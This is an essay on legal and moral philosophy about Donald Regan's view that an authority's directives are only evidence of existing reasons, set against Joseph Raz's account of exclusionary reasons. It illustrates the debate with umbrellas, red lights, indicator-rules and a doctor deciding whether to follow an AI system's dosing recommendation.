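# Regan's evidential view of authority and its application to AI outputs

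## Directives, advice and the two kinds of authority

The evidential view of authority is a position in legal and moral philosophy. It holds that an authority's instruction may have effects that matter, but that otherwise it bears on what a person should do only as evidence of reasons that already existed. Donald Regan, a professor of law and philosophy (University of Michigan Law School, *Donald Regan*), developed the view in the 1980s in a long argument with Joseph Raz (1939–2022). Raz taught at Oxford and Columbia, and Finnis (2025), in *Joseph Raz*, ranks him as the outstanding legal philosopher of the past half-century. Raz thought that a legitimate authority's instruction gives the hearer a new reason to act, which replaces some of the reasons the hearer already had.

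The dispute developed in debates about law, particularly over whether a statute binds anyone just by being a statute. Little of it depends on courts or parliaments, so it also applies to AI outputs about what people should do. Understanding it requires a few distinctions, most of which philosophers in this field often illustrate with examples about an umbrella.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

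Raz and Regan both treat a reason for action as a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that it will rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. Someone's belief that it will rain explains why he carries one, but is not itself a reason to carry it. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, finds this distinction in Raz's early work, and Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”*, says he is as committed to it as Raz is.

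A reason for belief is a fact that counts in favour of thinking something true. A dark sky and a forecaster's word are both reasons to believe that rain is coming, though neither is itself rain.

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd uses this difference to separate advice from a command. In *Challenging Authority* (1991), she imagines someone reliable about the weather advising a friend to take an umbrella. The friend now has better grounds for thinking that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep her dry. Those facts, together with her wish to stay dry, are her reasons for taking it. They existed before the advice, which adds no further reason and only makes it more probable, from her standpoint, that they hold. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) makes the same point about a picnic. A forecast of rain does not change how pleasant it would be to eat outdoors or how unpleasant it would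 be to get soaked.

The adviser has the theoretical authority of an expert, whose word is a reason to believe something. Hurd's test is that X has this authority for Y if and only if X's saying that Y ought to do something gives Y a reason to believe that there are reasons for Y to do it. So an expert can speak with theoretical authority about what someone ought to do, such as take an umbrella, as well as about the weather.

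### Requests and commands

A request, by contrast, can add a reason to act without providing new information. When someone asks a friend for help, the friend may already know about the need. If she wonders why she should help, "because I asked you to" is still a sensible answer, and it gives her a reason in addition to their friendship and the need itself.

Philosophers call a reason of this sort content-independent. H.L.A. Hart, Raz's teacher, first set out the idea. Raz explains that such a reason is only loosely connected to the act it supports. It exists because somebody said so, and within limits the same person could have created a reason for a different act, even the opposite one, by saying something else. An expert's word can look content-independent too, since the friend would have left the umbrella at home if the forecaster had said to. But she trusts the forecaster only because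 his words tend to match the weather. If they didn't, he would have no authority, whereas a request can give a reason without having to match anything.

A friend who receives a request may weigh it and refuse. Hurd calls the requester's standing "influential authority" and distinguishes it sharply from the authority a mother claims when she tells her son to take his umbrella. When the boy, who hates the umbrella, asks why he must, she answers, "Because I told you to." She means her words to settle the matter even if he can find no other reason to take it, rather than to be weighed against his dislike.

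Her utterance is a directive. It tells someone to do something, and she means him to do it because she said so. In issuing it, she claims practical authority, the standing to give others reasons for action, normally duties, by telling them what to do. On Hurd's definition, X has practical authority over Y if and only if X's instruction gives Y a reason that is new, content-independent and sufficient by itself.

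An utterance's grammar doesn't show whether it is a directive. A friend who says "take an umbrella" uses the imperative but may only be advising. Laws seldom use the imperative, even when they forbid something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) cites the Canadian Criminal Code, which forbids advocating genocide by stating that anyone who does so is guilty of an offence and liable to up to five years in prison.

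### The puzzle about obedience

Hurd imagines a driver waiting at a red light on a deserted boulevard, on a clear night at two in the morning. He waits because he takes the light as a command. If it were advice, it would be bad advice and he could ignore it.

On an ordinary view of practical reason, a person should do what the balance of reasons favours, as best she can judge it. An instruction that agrees with her judgement seems idle, because she would have done the thing anyway, while one that conflicts with it seems to require her to act unreasonably. How could someone else's say-so make it rational for her to do what she thinks the reasons oppose?

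Robert Paul Wolff gave the puzzle its best-known modern form in 1970. He said that to obey is to do what someone tells you because he tells you to, and that a person who does this has given up her autonomy. He concluded in favour of anarchism. Wolff's worry is moral, while Hurd's is about rationality. She thinks hers is more basic, since Wolff wants to protect a person's power to act on her own assessment of the reasons. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), describes the difficulty as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

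The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a quick reply to Wolff. Promises and contracts also involve a surrender of judgment, and an anarchist society would need plenty of both. Handing over some decisions may even leave a person more time for the ones she cares about. This shows that Wolff cannot object to every surrender of judgment, but not how any particular surrender can be rational, which Raz set out to explain.

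### Exclusionary reasons

Raz begins his answer by observing that people do not always decide by weighing reasons. In an example Perry recounts, a soldier's superior orders him to do something he thinks unjustified. According to Raz, the soldier treats the order as a reason not to act on his own view of the merits, rather than as a weighty reason to be balanced against others. If he disobeys and was right about the merits, his officer will be torn, because the soldier did what the circumstances called for but was wrong to set the order aside. Raz takes these mixed feelings as a sign that two standards of assessment apply.

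Raz calls ordinary considerations of interest, desire or morality first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some other reason. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. It prevails over any reason within its scope, whatever their relative weight, because it excludes that reason rather than outweighing it. On this account, a command from a practical authority is both a first-order reason to do as commanded and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing so.

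Exclusionary reasons are less drastic than they sound because they are limited in two ways. First, they have a scope, so one may exclude considerations of convenience but not grave moral ones. Second, they govern only action, so a soldier may think an order through and privately conclude that it is stupid, but he may not act on that conclusion.

Raz thought that exclusionary reasons also arise well outside armies and courts. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes Raz's example of Ann at length. A friend offers Ann a complicated investment, and the offer expires at midnight. After a long and upsetting day, she does not trust her own judgment, and she treats this as a reason not to act on the merits of the offer. She turns it down but insists that she has not found it to be a bad investment.

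Hurd finds this unconvincing. She argues that Ann's tiredness is a reason for belief, because it is evidence that Ann may have misjudged the merits and that the deal may have drawbacks she cannot see tonight. If so, Ann is still acting on the balance of ordinary reasons. She is sensibly giving her own judgment less weight, and her tiredness does not exclude any of those reasons. Regan argues similarly against Raz about directives.

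Philosophers still disagree about whether exclusionary reasons exist. Himma lists objections from Daniel Whiting, who denies that anyone can choose which reasons to act for, and from Noam Gur, who accepts the concept but thinks it unreasonable to exclude a valid reason completely. Himma himself objects that exclusionary reasons serve no purpose. According to Moore, Raz defended the concept for some fifty years with hardly a change. However, Raz said in his 1975 book that even an expert's advice, such as that of a friend who knows the stock market, is an exclusionary reason, and he had apparently given up that view by 2010.

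### Raz's three theses

Raz proposed what he called the service conception to explain whose commands affect a person's reasons. On this view, authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them. He built the conception from three theses, all of which can be illustrated with an arbitrator. *Raz and Argument from Authority Part One* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes two people who are in dispute over loud music in the evenings and agree to let a third person decide.

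Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, states the dependence thesis as the claim that an authority should base its directives on reasons that actually apply to the people it directs. The arbitrator should therefore consider what the music means to one neighbour and how the noise affects the other. She may notice considerations that neither of them thought of, but she should not rule for one of them because she likes that neighbour better.

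The normal justification thesis concerns why the neighbours should accept the arbitrator's authority. It holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by taking the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. An authority could meet this test by being wiser, or by being better placed to bring about something that everyone has reason to want. The test applies to each person separately, so its result can vary from person to person, and Perry reports Raz's view that most governments have less authority over most of their citizens than they claim. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021), draws attention to the further condition that people must be able to form reliable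 beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, which would rule out an arbitrator whose excellence was hidden from them.

According to the pre-emption thesis, each neighbour should treat her ruling as a reason that replaces the ones she was there to assess, not as one more to weigh alongside them. Regan disagrees most sharply with Raz's argument that a legitimate directive replaces other reasons in this way, but he could accept much of the rest of Raz's account.

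### The exchange, 1986 to 1990

Raz published the full theory in *The Morality of Freedom* in 1986. Regan's article "Law's Halo", published the same year, contains the first version of his argument that a directive is only evidence of reasons. Regan did not present the argument as an attack on Raz, and in a footnote that Hurd quotes, he granted that a reader who likes large questions might think he had little to say that Raz had not already said.

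The disagreement became public in 1989, when the *Southern California Law Review* devoted an issue to Raz's work. Regan contributed "Authority and Value", and Raz answered him and the other contributors in "Facing Up". Such a reply was unusual for Raz, who tended to move on to a new subject after writing about one, as Levine (1989), in *The Works of Joseph Raz*, recalls from a conversation.

Regan replied in 1990 with "Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of 'Obey'". He says that he and Raz look very similar against the whole range of political philosophy, and that they mostly agree on what they disagree about. The exception is how directives function as reasons, and whether a person who follows authority properly can be said to "obey" it. Regan blames himself for some of the confusion because he stayed too close to Raz's terminology in 1989, and he thought the 1990 essay should have come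 first.

### A doctor and a dose

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe a drug at the usual dose. An AI system with access to the patient's records returns the output "halve the dose". The doctor has read the same records and sees no reason to do so. The system has a better track record than she does on questions of this kind, and it is right this time. The patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, so the usual dose would build up in the blood.

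The state of the kidneys was already a reason to halve the dose before the system produced any output. If the output is like the forecaster's advice, it adds nothing to the case for halving the dose, but it gives the doctor a reason to believe that there is such a case, somewhere in the records or in pharmacology, which she has missed. If it is like the mother's instruction, the output is itself a reason to halve the dose, and the doctor should stop acting on her own reading of the chart. The imperative form of the output doesn't settle which kind it is, just as it doesn't in the umbrella example.

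In this version of the case, the doctor should halve the dose on both accounts, so the accounts are hard to tell apart. Their implications differ if the system has made a mistake. Suppose the patient's kidneys are fine and the output is based on another patient's blood test. If the output was evidence, the doctor had good grounds for thinking there was a reason to halve the dose, but there was none. If it had practical authority, there was a reason to halve the dose despite the mistake.

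## Regan's argument that a directive is only evidence of reasons

### From a red light to two kinds of reason

Regan's argument grew out of a question about law. In *Law's Halo* (1986) he denies, as many of his contemporaries did, that people have any general moral obligation to obey the law. But he shares the strong inclination of people in a reasonably just society to feel that law has some moral standing, which he calls its halo. He wants to justify the halo by clarifying law's moral significance, though he expects the halo to look different afterwards.

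Regan's test case is a driver at a red light in the desert. To rule out ordinary reasons to stop, Regan stipulates that nobody sees the driver go through, so he sets no bad example, and that going through will not weaken his resolve to obey other laws when obeying them would do some good. If people had a general obligation to obey the law, the driver would still have some reason to stop, and Regan finds none. He credits much of this argument to a 1973 article by M. B. E. Smith. Hurd acknowledges that her driver on the deserted boulevard is a version of the same case. Regan thinks a driver in traffic does have a moral obligation to stop, because the law has led other people to expect that.

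Regan explains the pull that the driver in the desert feels by distinguishing two kinds of reason. An intrinsic reason is a fact that matters in itself to what one should do, while an indicative reason matters only as a sign that an intrinsic reason is present. The legal philosopher Kokešová (2025), in *Donald Regan vs. servisní koncepce autority*, illustrates the distinction with a harmful chemical. Its harmfulness is an intrinsic reason not to swallow it. If an animal has died after eating some, the death is an indicative reason, because it suggests that the chemical is harmful.

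A red light matters because it is normally an excellent sign of danger. In the desert, the driver can see that there is none. On Regan's view, directives in general are good signs of reasons because authorities tend to be well informed. This partly justifies the law's halo. A law deserves attention because of what it probably indicates, even though nobody has to obey it just because it is the law.

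Regan introduced the two terms in 1986, replaced them in 1989 with reasons for action "in the strict sense" and "in the loose sense", and returned to them in 1990. By then he also thought that Raz's phrase "reason for belief" meant nearly the same as "indicative reason". People have reasons to believe many things that have no bearing on action, but Regan thinks the two phrases can plausibly be treated as equivalent if those reasons are set aside.

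### The argument from borrowed force

Regan accepts the three theses of Raz's service conception, as Kokešová reads him, but he denies that they make a directive a new reason. His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. An authority is legitimate because following its directives helps people do what their other reasons already require.
2. Something that helps people in this way need not matter in itself to what they should do.
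3. Apart from its causal effects, a directive helps by indicating what those other reasons require.
4. So the legitimacy of an authority is no ground for counting its directives as intrinsic reasons. Their force is borrowed from the reasons they indicate.

Raz himself supplied the first step. The second is easy to accept for other kinds of help, such as a map. Suppose a good map helps a hiker reach a hut before dark. Her reasons for taking the left fork are that the hut lies that way and that night is coming. If the map is wrong about the fork, she has no separate reason to go left just because the map shows that route. Regan sees an "incongruity" between treating authority as a facilitator, as Raz's account of legitimacy does, and treating its directives as "facts that matter in themselves".

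The third step's qualification about causal effects mainly covers coordination, where Regan allows that a directive can matter because of what it causes.

The argument shows only that Raz has given no ground for thinking that directives are intrinsic reasons; they might still be intrinsic reasons on some other ground. Regan relies on economy to conclude that directives are only evidence of reasons. Raz thought that authorities must give new reasons to fulfil their function, and that this justifies their doing so. Regan reads the same theses in a way that lets authorities fulfil their function without giving new reasons, and concludes that the justification fails. This is a good reply to Raz, but it has less force against Stephen Darwall, who would reject the first step because he thinks practical authority rests on a standing to hold people to account, which expertise cannot supply.

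Raz could reply that a directive is a derivative reason. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) explain his position with the example of a speed limit. Over the years, a driver who keeps to the posted limit will conform better to her other reasons than one who keeps trying to work out the fastest safe speed. On Raz's account, this shows that the limit is a reason for her, and not just that she should drive as if it were.

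Regan can agree that she should drive as if the speed limit were a reason, but it takes a further argument to show that it is one. Many genuine reasons are derivative. The fact that a bus goes to the hospital is a reason for a visitor to catch it, and this reason derives from his reason to get there. But the bus matters because it takes him there, and the speed limit does nothing comparable apart from its effects on other drivers and the police. Raz needs a derivative reason that works neither by causing anything nor by indicating anything, and it is hard to find one in the idea of a service.

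In *Because I Said So*, the legal philosopher Edmundson says that if there were legitimate political authorities, doing as they directed would have value in itself, as keeping a promise does even when there was no good reason to make it. A believer in practical authority therefore has to explain how an official could give an act such value just by issuing a directive, which Edmundson considers the central mystery about political authority. Regan's indicative reasons don't raise this problem. Edmundson compares them to the Road Runner pointing out to Wile E. Coyote that he is standing on thin air. The coyote then has a reason to brace himself only in the sense that he has learned of one.

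### The charge of circularity

Raz might try to show directly that certain acts bind people by arguing that it would be good if they did. Regan discusses this kind of argument in connection with consent to government, and he objects that it is circular to try to prove in this way that consent is an intrinsic reason.

The objection can be reconstructed as a dilemma. Suppose someone argues that consent binds because it then lets people commit themselves to their society, which is valuable. If people actually enjoy this value, they must really be committed, so the argument assumes that consent binds. If they would enjoy it only if consent bound them, the argument shows that it would be good for consent to bind, which doesn't establish that it does.

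An argument that directives must bind because people would then act better faces the same difficulty. People who treat directives as binding may well act better, but that could be true even if the directives had no binding force of their own.

Regan's charge is narrower than it may look. Raz describes consent as an act that creates an obligation by being intended to create one. Regan asks why such an act succeeds, and does not object to its being self-referential. He thinks Raz's argument from respect for law is more promising, because it may not have the form "it would be a good thing if". In *Law's Halo* he also says that promises often create moral obligations, of widely varying strength, although he denies that there is any such thing as "the obligation to keep promises".

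Raz's later work on promising raises the same question. Kokešová reports that he suggests people have reason to keep promises because promising is a valuable tool for running one's own life. A defender could answer that promising does have this value, since people rely on promises and plan around them. That answer avoids the circularity by appealing to the expectations and plans that promises cause, but Regan never denied that an utterance can matter through its effects.

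### What "obey" can mean

Wolff defines obeying as doing what someone tells you because he tells you to, and "because" can mean two things here. A patient may take a pill because her doctor's instruction shows that she has good reason to take it. A recruit may polish his boots because the sergeant told him to, and regard the order as a reason in itself. Regan's premises allow the patient's kind of obedience, but they rule out the recruit's unless someone can show that the order matters in itself.

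Whether the patient really obeys her doctor is partly a question about how we use the word "obey", but her case also differs in practice from the recruit's. She loses her reason for taking the pill if she learns that the doctor misread her chart, whereas the recruit is still under orders even if he learns that his boots will be thrown away tonight. This difference is also why Regan presses Raz about directives that are clearly mistaken.

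Regan's view does not allow people to disregard the law whenever they feel like it. Raz had suggested that a citizen may trust the institutions of a generally good legal system. In *Law's Halo*, Regan emphasizes what a citizen is morally required to do before she disobeys. A law against dumping some chemical is evidence that dumping it hurts people, and it would be reckless to ignore that evidence without investigating.

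Kokešová argues that Regan's theory leads back to the stronger kind of obedience, using a classification by the philosopher David Enoch. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car only triggers the driver's existing reason not to kill people. A manager who orders an employee to draft a document triggers her existing reason to follow his orders, and also decides what she must do to act on it. He intends her to recognise that he is doing this. Enoch calls what the manager does giving a reason robustly.

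On Regan's view, people may have reason to adopt an indicator-rule, which is a rule that gets better results than judging each case afresh. One such rule may be to follow a certain authority's directives. Kokešová thinks that when this authority then orders people to pay a tax, it robustly gives them a reason to pay. They have to pay this particular tax because the authority has willed it, so the reason is new to them.

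Kokešová's own comparison counts against her. She imagines a teacher who resolves to do whatever his friend Tomáš says about a certain kind of moral question, because Tomáš has excellent judgment. As long as Tomáš thinks he is only giving advice, he merely triggers the teacher's resolution. On her account, if Tomáš learned of the resolution, began to mean his words as commands, and made this plain, he would begin to give new reasons. But his judgment, which was the teacher's reason for the resolution, would be no better than before. It is hard to see what the teacher would now have reason to do that he didn't already. Kokešová may be right that the reason is new, in the sense that someone else's will settles its content. But Regan denies a different claim, that the command matters in itself.

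### Hurd's route to the same view of law

Hurd reaches a similar view of law by elimination. A law might work like a command, a request or a piece of advice. She rules out commands because she thinks that nobody can solve the puzzle about obedience, and that practical authority is therefore incoherent.

A law might instead work like a request and add one more reason to the balance. Hurd considers this coherent, but finds that neither reciprocity, gratitude, consent nor a more general duty gives citizens a distinctively legal obligation to do as the state asks. The remaining possibility is that laws work like advice. If they have any authority, it must be theoretical, and a law is then a guide to reasons that existed before anyone enacted it.

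A citizen may still be bound to do what a law prescribes, but according to Hurd, her obligation comes from the balance of reasons, not from the law. The law is evidence of that balance, and it may be irrational for her to ignore such good evidence. Hurd accepts that legal obligation as traditionally understood would then be an illusion, and that legal philosophy would need an "unprecedented facelift".

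Hurd and Regan agree about law but rely on different premises. Regan can allow that practical authority makes sense, since he only denies that Raz has shown directives to be intrinsic reasons. If exclusionary reasons are coherent, Hurd's argument by elimination fails, but Regan's argument is unaffected. Hurd's argument, however, doesn't depend on Raz's account of legitimacy, so it also applies to people who reject that account.

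Her treatment of requests raises a difficulty for both of them. She concedes that a request gives a new reason, and she notes that theoretical authority cannot explain how people respond to beggars. If a request can create a reason, they need to explain why a command can't. Edmundson's explanation of requests would help. A person who makes a request brings it about that anyone who complies will please him, and people generally have some reason to give others a specific pleasure when they can. So a request creates a reason by changing the facts. A command can do that too, for instance when disobedience will anger or disappoint the commander, but then it matters for its effects, as Regan allows. Reasons of this sort are usually weak, and Edmundson stresses that a duty is much harder to create.

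### If reasons are evidence

Regan contrasts being evidence of a reason with being a reason in the strict sense. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence*, reject the contrast. They hold that a fact is a reason for someone to perform an act if and only if it is evidence that she ought to perform it. If they are right, a directive from a reliable authority is a reason to act because it is evidence about what one ought to do.

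They understand evidence in terms of probability. Where F is some fact, F is a reason for a person to act just in case

Pr(she ought to act | F) > Pr(she ought to act).

F makes it more probable that she ought to do the act, and the more F raises the probability, the stronger the reason. Kearns and Star count this in favour of their view, because reasons vary in strength, outweigh one another and combine, just as pieces of evidence do. John's excruciating pain is strong evidence that a passer-by ought to help him. His offer of five pounds for her help is weaker evidence, and the two together are stronger than either alone. Philosophers who treat "counting in favour" as a basic notion have less to say about what makes one reason stronger than another.

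Kearns and Star also appeal to the way people talk. The sentence "The wet ground is a reason to believe it is raining and to take an umbrella" is good English. Its single use of "reason" covers both the belief and the act, which would be surprising if reasons for belief were evidence and reasons for action were something else entirely.

Their argument from deliberation bears most directly on directives. If a fact is evidence that someone ought to do an act, it can help her correctly conclude that she ought to do it. Any fact that can help in this way, they say, is a reason to do the act. So evidence that one ought to act is a reason to act. They defend the middle step by arguing that if it were false, someone could find out what she ought to do without being aware of any reason to do it, which they find unattractive.

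Regan and Hurd would find it ordinary to know that one ought to do something without knowing why. A patient who takes a pill on good advice, for example, may know that she ought to take it but have no idea why. Kearns and Star come close here to assuming what Regan denies.

Star has connected the thesis with authority. In a note to their article, Star and Delmas mention that Star plans to treat the authority of reasons as the authority of evidence, and to use this to explain pre-emptive and exclusionary reasons differently from Raz. He thinks there are such reasons for belief as well as for action.

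### Counterexamples, and a reply for Regan

Brunero's *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations* collects the main objections to Kearns and Star, including one about a reason that is not evidence. Suppose you are choosing between two films for yourself and five friends. One friend, Harold, strongly prefers Film B, and whenever he strongly prefers a film, everyone else hates it. His preference is a reason to choose Film B, since his enjoyment counts as much as anyone's, but it is also good evidence that you ought to choose Film A. On the probability account, his preference cannot both raise and lower the chance that you ought to choose Film B, so it is a reason to choose Film B without being evidence that you ought to.

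Kearns and Star could reply that Harold's preference raises the chance relative to the part of your evidence that excludes what you know about his taste. Brunero answers that this counts too many things as reasons. If you exclude the same information, you would have a strong reason to defend Harold when your friends say he has terrible taste in films. But you have no such reason, because they are right.

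The more important objections for directives concern evidence that is not a reason. Brunero takes one from Guy Fletcher. A man is the only possible bone marrow donor for someone who badly needs a transplant, and he learns that he is a match. The match makes it more probable that he ought to donate, but his being able to donate isn't a reason to do so, because it only makes it possible for the patient's need to be a reason.

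In John Broome's example, which is closer to a directive, a reliable book contains the advice that you ought to eat cabbage. Brunero admits to conflicting intuitions about whether this advice is a reason to eat it. People do act on such advice without knowing any chemistry, so it seems to work as a reason. But a complete list of the points for and against eating cabbage would already include the facts that cabbage is low in calories and contains a certain beneficial compound, so adding the book's advice seems to count the same points twice. Kearns and Star could put the advice on the list and give it no additional weight, but then it is at best redundant.

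Brunero tries to settle the matter with cases in which the person concerned cannot use the evidence. In one case, Iris, who is reliable, tells you only that Janice has a very good reason to leave her husband. Her remark is evidence that Janice ought to leave him, so if Kearns and Star are right, it is also a reason for Janice to leave. That is very hard to believe. Similarly, a modern historian's statement that Lincoln had conclusive reason to avoid cabbage was surely never a reason for Lincoln to avoid it.

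Brunero argues that Kearns and Star blur the difference between reasons and facts about reasons. The fact that there are seven reasons to take a walk is not an eighth reason. In the same way, Iris's report that Janice had a reason did not itself give her one.

Regan can accept this diagnosis in full. On his view, someone who issues a good directive is in effect reporting that there are reasons for an act, often without giving them. The report may be excellent grounds for acting, and a sensible person will take account of it, but it isn't one of the things that make the act right.

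Kearns and Star might restrict their thesis to evidence that the person herself can use. This would deal with the cases of Janice and Lincoln while still counting the cabbage book as a reason. It would also bring their view quite close to Regan's, since an indicative reason is a fact that someone can properly use in deciding what to do. Regan seems to have the better account of what makes an act right, and Kearns and Star describe well what people can rely on when they decide. The disagreement between Regan and Kearns and Star about the word "reason" does little to help Raz, because a directive that counts as a reason on Kearns and Star's view still gets all its strength from its reliability as evidence.

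David McNaughton and Piers Rawling have raised a related worry about the limits of Kearns and Star's view. God reliably telling people what they ought to do seems quite different from God's command making it true that they ought to do it. Brunero reports that McNaughton and Rawling ask how anyone who holds that advice helps explain why people ought to act as advised can still distinguish the two. Regan and Raz disagree about the same distinction as it applies to human authorities.

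### The dose again

Both readings can be applied to the doctor who is about to prescribe the usual dose when an AI system returns the output "halve the dose". Suppose that, before seeing the output, she puts the chance that she ought to halve the dose at one in ten, and that the system recommends halving in 90 percent of cases where halving is right and 5 percent of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the output raises the chance to two in three (0.09 divided by 0.135). If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should halve the dose.

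Kearns and Star would call the output a strong reason to halve the dose, because it greatly raises the probability that the doctor ought to do so. Regan would call it an indicative reason. The intrinsic reason is that the drug would build up in the patient's blood and harm him. So far, the two views differ only in how they describe the case, and the doctor does the same thing on both.

Suppose she looks again and finds for herself that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. She is now practically certain that she ought to halve the dose, and would be just as certain if the system had been switched off, so the output adds almost nothing. If the output were a directive from a practical authority, it would still be a reason, however well she understood the kidneys. The case therefore distinguishes evidence, on either reading, from the kind of reason Raz had in mind.

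Regan's view differs from Kearns and Star's in the other version of the case, where the kidneys are healthy and the output is a mistake. For Regan, the doctor then had only a misleading sign of an intrinsic reason. Kearns and Star point out that misleading evidence is still evidence. If a generally accurate telephone book has the wrong number for John, the entry is still evidence of what his number is. So on their account the output was a reason to halve the dose, although the healthy kidneys, which the doctor didn't know about, were a stronger reason not to. They admit that philosophers' intuitions divide over a similar case, in which a thirsty man is about to drink from a poisoned glass and has no way of knowing that it is poisoned.

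The difference would show if the patient later asked the doctor why she had halved his dose. Kearns and Star think people justify their actions to one another by citing reasons, so on their view, if she mentioned the output, she would be giving part of a justification. On Regan's view, she would be explaining why it had been reasonable for her to think she had a justification.

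## How Regan allows following a directive without weighing it

Regan treats a directive only as evidence, but his view doesn't require a person to weigh it afresh every time. The doctor weighed the output when she worked out that it raised to two in three the chance that she ought to halve the dose. A doctor with forty patients can't do that for every prescription, and if Regan's view required it, that would be a good reason to prefer Raz's.

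But Regan's view is about what reasons there are, and it leaves open how people should decide. Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Andrej Vassiliou. Someone can believe that what a person ought to do depends entirely on the balance of reasons, and still advise that person not to decide by weighing them. For example, a chess player with ten seconds left should move by rules of thumb, even though the position determines whether a move is good or bad.

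### Rules that people adopt for themselves

On Regan's view, a person can decide without weighing by following an indicator-rule. As Kokešová presents it, a person has reason to adopt such a rule for situations in which she tends to decide badly because she is biased or lacks information or time. If following the rule in all of these situations would get better results overall than judging each one, she should adopt it, and may even be obligated to.

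Regan's own example is a university teacher who meets students every day and might start a relationship with one. The students are adults, but most are young and all are subordinate to him, so a relationship would probably be unequal. The student might be open to blackmail or stay in the relationship unwillingly. The teacher could consider each possible relationship on its merits, but he could almost never be sure that the particular student would come to no harm. Regan thinks he should adopt a rule instead. In Kokešová's wording, the rule is not to start relationships with students.

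The intrinsic reason for the rule is to avoid hurting a student. The fact that someone is a student is only an indicative reason, a sign that a relationship might hurt her. Regan describes an indicator-rule as "a special use we can make of certain unusually reliable indicative reasons". The teacher lets the sign settle what he will do instead of asking in each case how strong it is.

Once he adopts the rule, he applies it automatically. When a relationship seems about to begin, he only needs to know whether the other person is a student. He doesn't have to tell anyone about the rule, since he has imposed it on himself.

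The teacher also shouldn't go looking for reasons to revise the rule. If he reopened the question every time, he would be judging case by case again, with the same poor information, and the rule would be useless. But he may still come across a reason to change it. Suppose a student enrols who is his own age, doesn't plan to finish the degree and doesn't care about her results. In Regan's view a relationship with her would not be unequal, so the rule is too restrictive. The teacher may replace it with one that allows for such cases, and the old rule then gives him no reason to follow it.

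Kokešová also gives a more innocent example. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever there is a cloud in the sky discovers that only dark clouds bring rain, and from then on she takes it only when the clouds are dark. She has no remaining reason to carry it under white clouds, because the old rule mattered only as a way of staying dry and she now has a better rule.

### Following an authority as a rule

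An indicator-rule can also refer to what somebody else says. According to Kokešová, Regan thinks many people have reason to adopt the rule "follow the directives of (the entity in question)". Coordination aside, they have this reason in areas where the entity knows more than they do, so that they get better results by following its directives than they could alone.

Someone who adopts such a rule still weighs evidence, but she does most of the weighing beforehand, when she considers how reliable the authority is, on which subjects, and how her own judgment compares. After that, she needs to check only that a directive comes from the right source and concerns the right subject. Suppose a cook has good grounds for trusting a food-safety agency about storage. When the agency directs kitchens to keep a product below five degrees, he sets the fridge accordingly, without estimating how likely five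 is to be the right number.

### How the rule differs from an exclusionary reason

Someone watching the cook could not tell whether he was following an indicator-rule or treating the directive as an exclusionary reason, because either way he doesn't act on his own opinion about the product. Regan says that directives often have an "indicative exclusionary force", which his account of indicator-rules is meant to explain. He agrees with Raz that people should often keep their own view of the merits out of a decision, but he explains this differently.

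On Regan's account, the cook sets his own opinion aside because he would make worse decisions if he consulted it. The directive itself gives him no additional reason to do so, as it would on Raz's account.

The two accounts differ more clearly when the cook learns something new. Suppose he finds out that the agency misread a table, and that the product keeps safely at eight degrees. On Regan's view, he then has no reason to keep the product below five degrees, unless an inspector might fine him. Raz holds that people should generally follow even a legitimate authority's mistaken directives, since they would otherwise lose the benefit of having an authority. Raz could say that the discovery ends the agency's authority over the cook on this subject, or that the mistake is clear enough to count as an exception. He needs some such limit to remove the cook's reason to comply, because he thinks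 the directive itself created one, which Regan denies.

They would also assess the cook differently if he ignored a directive on a hunch and happened to be right. Raz thinks people have mixed feelings about such cases because two standards apply, as with the soldier who rightly disobeys. Regan can explain the same feelings by saying that what the cook did was harmless but he was reckless in deciding to do it. This explanation seems sufficient, and it fits with Himma's conclusion that something else could do whatever exclusionary reasons do in deliberation.

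Rocchè points out that people need some procedure for deciding, and asks of Raz's theory why they should choose the one that best keeps them to the reasons an authority has not excluded, when they could choose the one that best serves all the reasons they started with. Rocchè leaves the question open, but it helps Regan, because his indicator-rules are procedures that people choose to best serve all their reasons.

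### Whether adopting the rule creates a new reason

Kokešová objects that such a rule lets the authority give new reasons, though her example of Tomáš suggests that these reasons are new only because someone else decides their content. But she also argues that adopting any indicator-rule already gives a person a new reason, much as making a promise does. She takes Regan's warning against constant re-examination to mean that people should follow a rule because it is a rule. If so, someone who adopts a rule triggers a general reason to follow rules and also gives herself a new reason to follow that one.

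Kokešová anticipates the objection that indicator-rules lapse too easily to be reasons. She answers with the example of a promise to water someone's plants while he is away. If he phones to say that another friend has already watered them, the reason to water them disappears, but it existed until then.

She is right that a real reason can lapse, but promises and indicator-rules lapse in different ways. A person who decides that watering the plants is a waste of time can't just drop her promise, because only the owner can release her from it. The woman with the umbrella needs no such release, since her old rule loses all its force as soon as she learns about dark clouds, as one would expect if its force came entirely from its usefulness. Regan's warning is a reason not to keep re-examining a useful rule, but it doesn't support a rule that has turned out to be useless.

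A second part of Kokešová's argument relies on an example from Enoch. A brutal dictator's son, who has no authority himself, orders you to do something. If you refuse, he will get angry, and his father will hurt innocent people. Kokešová agrees that the son gives you no new reason. You already had a reason to protect innocent people, and you could act on it in another way if you found one. She thinks a political authority is different, because the only way to act on a reason to follow its directives is to do what it directs.

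But on Regan's view, people have deeper reasons for following the authority. Suppose a factory owner follows a directive about chemical waste to avoid poisoning anyone. If she discovers a safer method than the one it prescribes, using it will serve that reason better. As with the dictator's son, obeying was only one way of acting on the reason.

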